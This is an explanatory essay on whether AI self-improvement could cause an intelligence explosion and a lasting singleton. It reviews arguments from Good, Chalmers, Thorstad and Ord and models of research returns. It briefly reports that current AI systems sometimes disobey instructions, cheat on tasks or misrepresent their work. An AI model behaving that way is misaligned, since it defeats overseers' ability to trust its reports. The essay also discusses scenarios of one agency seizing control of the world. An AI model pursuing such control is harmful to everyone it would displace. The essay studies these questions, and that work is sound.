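# Intelligence explosion and singleton: how plausible they are, and how far present decisions shape the long-run future

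## The question and its terms

An intelligence explosion is a very large and rapid rise in the capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems doing the research that leads to better AI systems. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which nobody can displace. Writers have often discussed the two together because an explosion might put one company, government or machine so far ahead that it could take control of the world and keep it.

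That expectation contains four claims:

1. AI could accelerate its own development without outside help, meaning without a growing supply of human researchers or computer chips.
2. Such an acceleration could give one agency control of the world.
3. Control of that kind could last, perhaps for as long as civilisation does.
4. What people decide now affects whether the result is good or malevolent.

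"Malevolent" here describes a long-run future under an agency that wants or welcomes serious harm. It excludes futures under an agency that is merely indifferent to people or mistaken about what is good for them. Those might be just as terrible to live in, but they would have different causes and probably call for different precautions.

### How the claims come apart

Each of the four claims can be true while another is false, so evidence for one shouldn't be treated as evidence for the others. People make this mistake because they tend to argue for all four at once.

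Suppose AI research speeds up tenfold at three companies in two countries, and their systems stay within weeks of each other. All three become enormously more capable, but none can overrule the others. This would be an intelligence explosion in a multipolar world, where several independent powers persist. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) allow for something like this, as they think the spread of capabilities between actors could help preserve checks on power. They also think an explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that faster progress widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which is a reason to lean towards the second possibility. At ten times the old pace, a rival three months behind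 trails by what used to be two and a half years of work.

A singleton can form without an intelligence explosion. Governments could create one slowly by treaty, with no AI involved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and his examples in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and even a world whose cultures have all come to hold the same values.

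Gaining control also does not guarantee keeping it. A regime that conquered the world with AI might break up forty years later in a quarrel over the succession. Bostrom says only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies develop far enough to stop internal challengers. Permanence is also possible without a singleton. Two blocs, each able to destroy the other, could keep their borders and constitutions fixed for a thousand years. Lock-in is the general term for a state in which some feature of civilisation becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time.

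The claim about present choices is separate from the sequence of explosion, singleton and permanent control. If all sufficiently advanced minds end up with the same values whatever their starting point, all three could happen, and who built the first system, or how carefully, would make no difference to which values end up in charge. Present choices might also matter a great deal even if AI progress stays gradual and power stays divided. For example, a law passed this decade on police use of AI could shape how states treat their citizens for generations. If an explosion does come, the timing of choices may matter too. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some safeguards, such as agreements to share power afterwards, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

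If an intelligence explosion has a 50% chance of happening, an explosion has a 50% chance of producing a singleton, and that singleton has a 50% chance of lasting, then the whole sequence has a one in eight chance. The overall chance of a lasting singleton could still be higher, because one could also arise without an explosion.

### Where the ideas come from

According to a timeline of early arguments in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1959 and gave it that name in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at all such activities would also be better at designing machines, and an intelligence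 explosion would follow.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity" and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come through AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological enhancement of the brain. Vinge also made an early form of the claim that present choices shape the long-run future. He thought nobody could prevent the Singularity but that people had the "freedom to establish initial conditions". He compared this to starting an avalanche, where the right nudge might not be clear.

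The term "recursive self-improvement" came later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it, and plausibly with coining it, in writings of 2001 and 2008. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky listed "recursive self-enhancement" among the reasons why AI might pass the human level quickly, and asked whether such a mind would be benevolent or malevolent. In his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008), he argued more boldly that a process that is good at improving other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or take off ("FOOM", in his word), and is very unlikely to produce progress at anything like a human pace.

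Yudkowsky did not think every self-improvement loop would lead to an intelligence explosion, though. In a discussion of *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. A compiler that optimises its own code doesn't take off, because a loop whose output is flat or bounded can stay stuck indefinitely. He was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that AI would behave so differently from earlier sources of growth. Their exchange became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

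Bostrom's note on singletons treats a breakthrough in AI as one of several routes to a singleton. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) focused on that route, and did more than any other work to lead readers to connect an intelligence explosion with a singleton. In a review, Brundage (2015) judged the book more rigorous and comprehensive than earlier literature.

### Five technical terms

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers by repeatedly having the model predict text or attempt tasks and then correcting it. The largest training runs can take three months or more.

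Compute is the total amount of computation used to train a model, run it afterwards, or test research ideas. A job that occupies 1,000 chips for 90 days uses the same compute as one that occupies 3,000 of the same chips for 30 days.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If a new method gets the same result from half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is between nine and ten doublings, or roughly one every nine months.

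A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. In CORE-Bench, for example, a system must reproduce the results of a published scientific paper using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were scoring close to the maximum fifteen months later. Because systems can approach the maximum score on a single benchmark so quickly, researchers also combine many benchmarks into one score, called a capabilities index.

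An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. Doubling the number of researchers then raises the rate of discoveries by about 41%, since 2 to the power 0.5 is about 1.41. Economists like elasticities because they make it possible to include very different inputs, such as people and chips, in the same calculation.

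### Grades of self-improvement

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from five ideas that sound alike. The table compares them, with an example of how long successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency might take if the numbers of human researchers and chips stayed fixed.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems contribute to the making of better AI systems | 9 months, then 10, then 11 |
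| Full automation of AI research | AI systems do all of the research work | 3 months, then 4, then 5 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs | 9 months, then 8½, then 8 |
| Intelligence explosion | A very large and rapid rise in capabilities, from AI doing AI research | Ten doublings within a year, with capabilities rising to match, then a plateau |
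| Singular growth | Growth that, in a model, reaches infinity at a finite date | 24 months, then 12, then 6, and so on |

Authors use these terms differently, and they disagree most about "recursive self-improvement". Ord uses it for everything from a little AI help to a process that involves no people, and includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the term to Anthropic's remark that AI was helping to speed up AI research. So the claim that recursive self-improvement has begun is plainly true in Ord's sense but false in Anthropic's, and Anthropic itself says "We are not there yet". The wide sense is more convenient because it leaves open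 how much of the work people still do and whether progress speeds up at all.

The word "self" is also misleading, because it suggests a program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole organisation of AI systems, human staff, automated tests and data centres. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" only to mean that the process feeds into itself, without implying that a machine has a self.

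Cunningham and colleagues disagree with Good, who wrote as if full automation would make an explosion certain. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, an all-machine research staff can make rapid progress at first and then slow down, as in the table. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish automation from automatability, the point at which AI could match human researchers' improvements at equal cost. A company might pass that point and still keep its human researchers because of regulation or slowness to change.

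The first of the four claims depends on self-sustaining acceleration. AI progress has been fast for years, but companies kept adding chips and staff, and an acceleration that depends on adding them doesn't qualify. Cunningham and colleagues state the condition as an elasticity greater than 1, meaning that a 1% rise in the level of algorithmic efficiency must raise the speed of improvement by more than 1%, with outside inputs fixed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar condition, borrowed from the study of epidemics, in which a reproduction number must exceed 1. On this account, whether the process starts depends on whether each gain in research ability yields enough new research to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress, rather than on reaching a particular level of intelligence. The condition can also hold only for a while.

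The term "intelligence explosion" has at least three definitions in use. Chan and colleagues mean that years of advances take months or less. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, gave its participants a definition based on exponential growth, in which each AI system builds a better one faster than the last. Cunningham and colleagues mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ord considers a case where AI makes research ten times faster in a single, permanent jump, so that a decade of progress arrives every year but the pace rises no further. This is an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition but not by the other two, which require progress to keep accelerating. Showing that infinite growth is impossible therefore doesn't show that Chan and colleagues are wrong to worry.

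Singular growth becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord illustrates it with a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AIs that run on computers do research to make computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that half a year, and the total converges on four years. After the tenth doubling, infinitely many more must fit into the remaining day and a half or so.

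Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The time around the loop, which he calls the generation time, would have to shrink towards zero, but designing and training a new model takes some minimum amount of time. Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. Vinge meant something slightly different by the Singularity, namely the point where existing ways of predicting the future stop working.

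### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them; at Anthropic the share passed 80% by May. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by how long a person would need to do the software tasks that the systems complete in half of their attempts. That time rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about twelve hours two years later. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in widely used software within weeks. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure for the share of AI research work done by AI with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But the same systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in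 hours or days. In June, Anthropic's staff still judged Claude, the company's AI, far worse than skilled people at choosing which problems to work on.

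## Good's argument and its premises

Good's argument of 1965 takes up only three sentences. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and concluded that, since it could design even better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A machine that is better than any person at every intellectual task is possible.
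2. Designing machines is an intellectual task.
3. A better designer can make a still better designer.
4. Nothing stops the series early.

Good thought it only "more probable than not" that anyone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of quotations from the paper. He applied "unquestionably" to what would happen after it was built, and so to the claims that better designers make still better designers and that nothing stops this process early.

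### Chalmers's version and the proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split the argument into three steps. First, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. Soon after, there will be AI more intelligent than any human. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. All three steps carry the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to make others, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.

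Chalmers's step from human-level AI to more intelligent AI relies on what he called extendible methods, which people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's AI comes from machine learning, so this step of the argument looks fairly sound.

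The last step depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called it the most crucial assumption in the argument, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose each AI system designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. The 49th successor is then more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first system. Now suppose the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The series never ends, and every system is still more intelligent than its maker, but none is ever as much as 22% more intelligent than the first.

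Even if every designer can make a better designer, there may be no intelligence explosion. Good does not say how much better his "even better machines" would be, and his conclusion depends on the amount.

The thesis only has to hold for some kind of AI system that people can build, over enough generations to leave humans far behind. Chalmers also showed that the argument works without the idea of general intelligence. It can use a narrower ability, such as programming, as long as increases in that ability bring proportionate increases in the ability to create systems that have it. The abilities people care about, such as doing science or waging war, would also have to rise with it. Two years later he expressed mild disappointment that none of the 27 authors who commented on his paper for a journal's special issue had focused on the proportionality thesis.

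Good defended this thesis only briefly, pointing out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems relatively small, yet it led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it is weak evidence about later generations. Thorstad's second objection is that Good confuses intelligence with design ability, as many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem right, and they leave the thesis with little support, but they don't show that it is false.

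### Whether a machine could be better at everything

Chalmers gave two main arguments that human-level AI is possible. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he would have been surprised by human-level AI before about 2040.

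The premise looks much stronger now. *From AGI to ASI* lists achievements including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

These abilities are uneven, though, and Good's definition hides the problem, because a machine that is better at all intellectual tasks is by definition better at designing machines, while one that is better at only many of them might not be. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to training on tasks whose answers a program can check automatically. That progress need not carry over to the other abilities self-improvement requires. In one experiment Salvaggio describes, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished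 papers on AI and had the people who wrote the papers grade the results. The agents coped with the engineering but failed to recognise when an approach had gone wrong and they should start again.

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even automating AI research would not be enough for superintelligence. Ord similarly thinks that a system built with current methods might fail in fields where nobody can score the output cleanly, even if it had unlimited compute. AI research is only partly such a field, since a company can measure whether a new training method saves compute much more easily than whether a research programme was worth starting. An explosion might therefore bring enormous gains in programming and much smaller ones in political judgment.

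Another gap in Good's definition is that it only requires the machine to surpass any one person, whereas building an AI system takes thousands of people, using decades of other people's work. A machine could be cleverer than each employee of the company that made it and still be worse than the company at making AI. This is probably why *From AGI to ASI* uses large organisations of humans as its threshold for superintelligence. Running many copies of the machine would help it match the company, though the copies might all share the same blind spots.

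The AI researcher François Chollet took this line of thought much further in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on the body, surroundings and culture that a brain works with. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. In his view, most of what people call human intelligence is in their books, tools and institutions, so improving a single brain would achieve little. Chollet also argued that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. Scientists use earlier results to make further discoveries, but physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, despite far more people and money.

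In a published reply, Yudkowsky argued that the real world is orderly, so one way of learning can work in a great many situations and an intelligence doesn't have to be specialised for each. Against the claim that self-improving systems progress linearly, he cited the growth of the world economy, which is exponential or faster on almost any timescale. On science, he saw no more reason to think that humans are at the upper limit of ability than to think that chimpanzees were.

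The first part of this reply is persuasive, since brains that evolved among hunter-gatherers have worked out quantum mechanics. The second part is weaker, because the world economy's growth depended partly on a growing population and so was not self-sustaining. But the history of science is also an imperfect test of Good's argument, because scientists have improved their instruments and methods but hardly their brains, and Good's argument is about a process that improves the researcher.

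### Whether improvements get harder to find

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines could approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that growth would then stay fast. In one model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for example, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such claims are extraordinary and need a correspondingly large amount of evidence.

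The most serious objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy catches come first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chip-makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold, and they made up the difference with more people and money. AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the easy ideas run out no matter who does the research.

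Ideas do become harder to find, as Thorstad argues, but the pace of progress also depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. More efficient algorithms allow the same chips to run more AI researchers, so success at AI research enlarges the research staff in a way that success at drug research doesn't. Which effect is larger depends on the values in the growth equations, and Thorstad doesn't settle that by showing that ideas become harder to find.

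Thorstad also raises bottlenecks as an objection. If nine-tenths of a process can run arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This limit rules out infinite growth but not a tenfold speed-up.

Thorstad also expects physical limits to slow progress, for example because transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. So far, though, computing has kept getting cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades, despite several periods in which people expected the growth to end.

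The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but says it is credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities enough to matter for safety. Thorstad says less against this milder version, and allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. Together, the objections make a good case against growth that stays explosive through many orders of magnitude, but a much weaker one against five or ten years of progress happening in one.

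### Where the series might stop

Growth that looks explosive can also reach a limit. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing in the same way. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Ord lists several ceilings that AI might reach. They run here roughly from the nearest to the furthest:

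- **The starting system.** The first AI to take over the research may have flaws that cause progress to stall before any of the other limits matter.
- **Training data.** Much human knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on local context, and companies may be unable to collect it during a fast explosion. A system could then be very intelligent in general and still have no way to learn certain skills.
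- **The kind of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far worse than what some other method could do with the same compute.
- **The kind of hardware.** Similarly, the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Available resources.** Even with perfect algorithms and hardware, the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
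- **Intelligence itself.** An optimal reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game in which the other side had a large enough advantage, and it might find chaotic systems impossible to predict.

An intelligence explosion that stopped at the limits of its training data could produce a system that is superb at engineering but has ordinary gaps in its knowledge of people, rather than the nearly omniscient one often imagined. Different explosions might also stop at different levels of capability.

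Good claimed only that machines would leave human intelligence "far behind", and none of this refutes him. A ceiling on intelligence would refute him if it were close to the human level, but Chalmers sees little reason to expect that. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of possible intelligence. Still, the ceiling on what people can build with current methods could be much lower than the ceiling on intelligence itself, and *From AGI to ASI* treats the point at which such frictions take hold as unknown.

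### Exponential on one scale, linear on another

Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. It rests on a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves. In every case, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow even exponentially.

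But researchers usually score chess and Go in Elo points, and Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic measure of a player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and every 400 Elo points multiply those odds by ten. A program that gains 40 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against an opponent who never improves grow exponentially, by about 26% a year.

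The choice of scale can also make the proportionality thesis true or false. Suppose three successive AI systems score 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 on a test of design ability, each double the one before. Taking base-2 logarithms turns these scores into 10, 11 and 12. The gains are then 10% and 9%, so returns appear to diminish. Chalmers accepted that his argument would almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, and required only that the measure agree well enough with people's intuitive sense of intelligence. Ord isn't sure there is a fact about which scale is natural.

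Singular growth, in which a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, also appears on a logarithmic scale, but other changes of scale can remove it or create it. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. A system that does 99% of its tasks correctly fails once in 100 tasks on average, and one that does 99.9% correctly fails once in 1,000. At 100% it never fails, so the mean time between failures is infinite. A graph of this measure could therefore go to infinity by a certain date just because the system stopped making mistakes.

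Ord thinks METR's measure, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite result would mean that a system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

One way around the problem is to compare dates rather than scores. If companies take one year to reach a level of capability that would otherwise have taken them ten, that is true on every scale that ranks the systems in the same order. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion in this way, as years of advances taking months or less. But applying the definition requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

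### What survives of "unquestionably"

Good's argument is closest to unquestionable for a single step. If a machine is better than the whole organisation that built it at every part of the work, and if better machines are possible, then it should be able to build one. How many more steps follow, and whether they get larger or smaller, depends on facts about AI research that Good's definition doesn't include. Yudkowsky, who had been bolder in 2008, later treated this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as a question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra intelligence comes from using intelligence to improve itself, and called it an open problem. The argument supports little more than the claim that growth through many orders of magnitude is possible. It seems fair to call several years of progress in one year plausible, but any stronger claim needs support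 from measurements.

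## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fizzles out

Good's argument leaves open how much each improvement in AI helps with finding the next one. Most of the recent attempts to work this out start from an equation in Charles Jones's 1995 paper *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Jones was writing about technology in general, but his equation also shows fairly precisely what an intelligence explosion would need.

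### The standard model

Applied to AI, the equation is:

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of researchers, δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is, and ^ means "to the power of".

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress only 68% faster. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.625, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by about 35% unless more researchers join. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model always slows. As Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Jones suggested that technology had nonetheless kept growing exponentially because better technology allowed the population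 to grow exponentially too.

AI could play the part that population growth played for Jones. Suppose AI systems do all the research. The amount of AI labour is then the compute available to run them, C, multiplied by A, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

rate of improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

The exponent on A, which was 1 − β, is now p = 1 + λ − β. If compute stays fixed and p is above 1, each doubling of A raises its percentage growth rate, so progress accelerates. If p is below 1, progress slows. The exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Ord uses r for the exponent p, so Ord's r is a different quantity from the r in most other papers, although both have a threshold of 1.

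Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, gives the example of an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the two AIs need three months, then four AIs need four and a half, and progress is fizzling out. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

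Ideas get harder to find whether self-improvement accelerates or fizzles out. Each doubling also doubles the workforce, so progress accelerates if the work needed for the next doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.625, r is 1.2, which is near the threshold, and p is 1.125. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by about 9%. A reaches infinity in the model after a time of 8 divided by the initial growth rate, or eight years if A initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year. If λ is 0.5 instead, r is 0.8 and the growth rate falls by about 8% with each doubling.

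The two cases look similar at first. Suppose the first doubling takes a month in both. Efficiency then reaches 256 times its starting level after about six months in the accelerating case and about eleven in the fizzling one. In the accelerating model, efficiency reaches infinity just after the twelfth month, while in the other it takes until month 33 to complete its sixteenth doubling. So a fizzle can still involve a great deal of progress. Eth and Davidson find that even with r at 0.7, a first doubling in one month would lead to a roughly thirtyfold improvement within a year.

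### How large r is

Researchers can use the history of human research to estimate r before AI takes over. When research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. It is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Computer chips show why this ratio matters more than the productivity of each researcher. Between 1971 and 2014, chip-makers had to double their research effort just over four times to offset the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites. But the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period, which puts r at around 5. A field can therefore have an r far above the threshold even as ideas become much harder to find.

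Estimates for AI are lower. Eth and Davidson rely most on an analysis of computer vision (teaching machines to recognise images) by the research group Epoch AI, which estimates r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other areas range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published figures. It gives Eth and Davidson's overall range as 1 to 4 and includes Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21.

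These figures come from a period when people did the research and the supply of chips kept growing. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden try to adjust the computer vision figure to a world where AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips:

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
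| Efficient training also makes AI more capable, not just cheaper | 2.8 |
| Researchers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Hardware stops growing in scale, so there are no new easy discoveries at larger scales | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software comes closer to its limits | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6. Several adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold, and the first rests on small experiments and studies of human productivity, so it seems best to treat 1.2 as an informed guess.

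Past values of λ may also not apply. The leading AI companies have been growing their staff by a factor of two or three a year, whereas automation could multiply the research workforce much more suddenly. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the difficulty of dividing research among many workers may then matter far more than it has historically. If so, λ would be lower, which would also lower r.

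### More AI researchers or better ones

Ord points out that the standard model describes an explosion of efficiency or labour more than one of intelligence, because AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. This could make the model too pessimistic, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

Tadepalli argues that the standard model could also be too optimistic, because it assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

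Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of compute has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, so each has its own returns ratio with a threshold of 1.

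Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed to do a fixed set of tasks falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the number of researchers grows by a factor of about 2.4. This gives an efficiency ratio of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. The capability ratio, based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. On Tadepalli's assumptions, each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. One of these assumptions is that only a task's length determines whether AI can do it, which seems doubtful because AI systems are much better at some kinds of work than others.

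Tadepalli then drew values for all the inputs at random 200,000 times, and both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the draws reflect only the spread of published evidence within one model. The speed of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

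Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate. But they use much of the same evidence as the other estimates, so the broad agreement on values near 1 is weaker support than it looks. On present evidence, acceleration on fixed hardware is roughly as likely as not.

### How fast and how far

An r above 1 doesn't determine how large an explosion would be. Davidson and Houlden simulated this, starting from a company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company then gets no more chips, and nobody pauses the work to check that the new systems are safe. Each run of the simulation draws four values at random:

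- **The initial speed-up.** Software progress immediately becomes between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8.
- **The returns ratio.** At the start, r is between 0.4 and 3.6.
- **The distance to the limits of software.** Efficiency can improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten.
- **The value of extra labour.** Doubling the amount of AI labour raises the speed of progress by between 11% and 52%.

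The distance to the limits is probably the least certain of these. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first such AI takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning, so matching the brain's efficiency would be an improvement of about four orders of magnitude. They add another four to ten for ways AI could surpass the brain, such as learning from better teaching material and not being limited by the size of a skull. They admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

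In the model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. With the median values, r drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there, so the accelerating phase ends early and most of the improvement happens while progress is slowing.

In about 60% of the simulation's runs, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years do. The figures for the same amounts of progress within four months are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means the progress AI made in a typical year between 2020 and 2024, from hardware and software together. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that to software, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

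The simulation's results for a full year depend mostly on the initial speed-up. If software progress stayed six times faster, it would deliver three years of progress in one, and 60% of the sampled speed-ups are larger than six. Ten years in one would need a factor of 20, and 17% are larger than that. These shares nearly match the simulation's results, even though this calculation leaves out acceleration. Acceleration has a clearer effect over four months. At a constant speed, only about 21% of runs would produce three years of progress in that time, and none could produce ten.

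The median speed-up of 8 is lower than most of the estimates Davidson and Houlden collected. For example, a small survey of AI researchers implied between 10 and 28, and a simple economic model gave 15. But Davidson and Houlden assume that extra labour can partly make up for a fixed supply of compute for experiments, which is one of the main points in dispute.

### Chips and factories

If software research fizzles out on fixed hardware, AI progress could still speed up if AI improves the hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops. In the table, effective compute means compute adjusted for better algorithms, and the chances are rough guesses that ignore regulation and conflict.

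| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
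| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build factories | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth |

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots and factories, so even small improvements in robot design would push the returns above the threshold. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops. In one scenario it finds plausible, a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude, and a slower explosion through chips and factories follows some time later.

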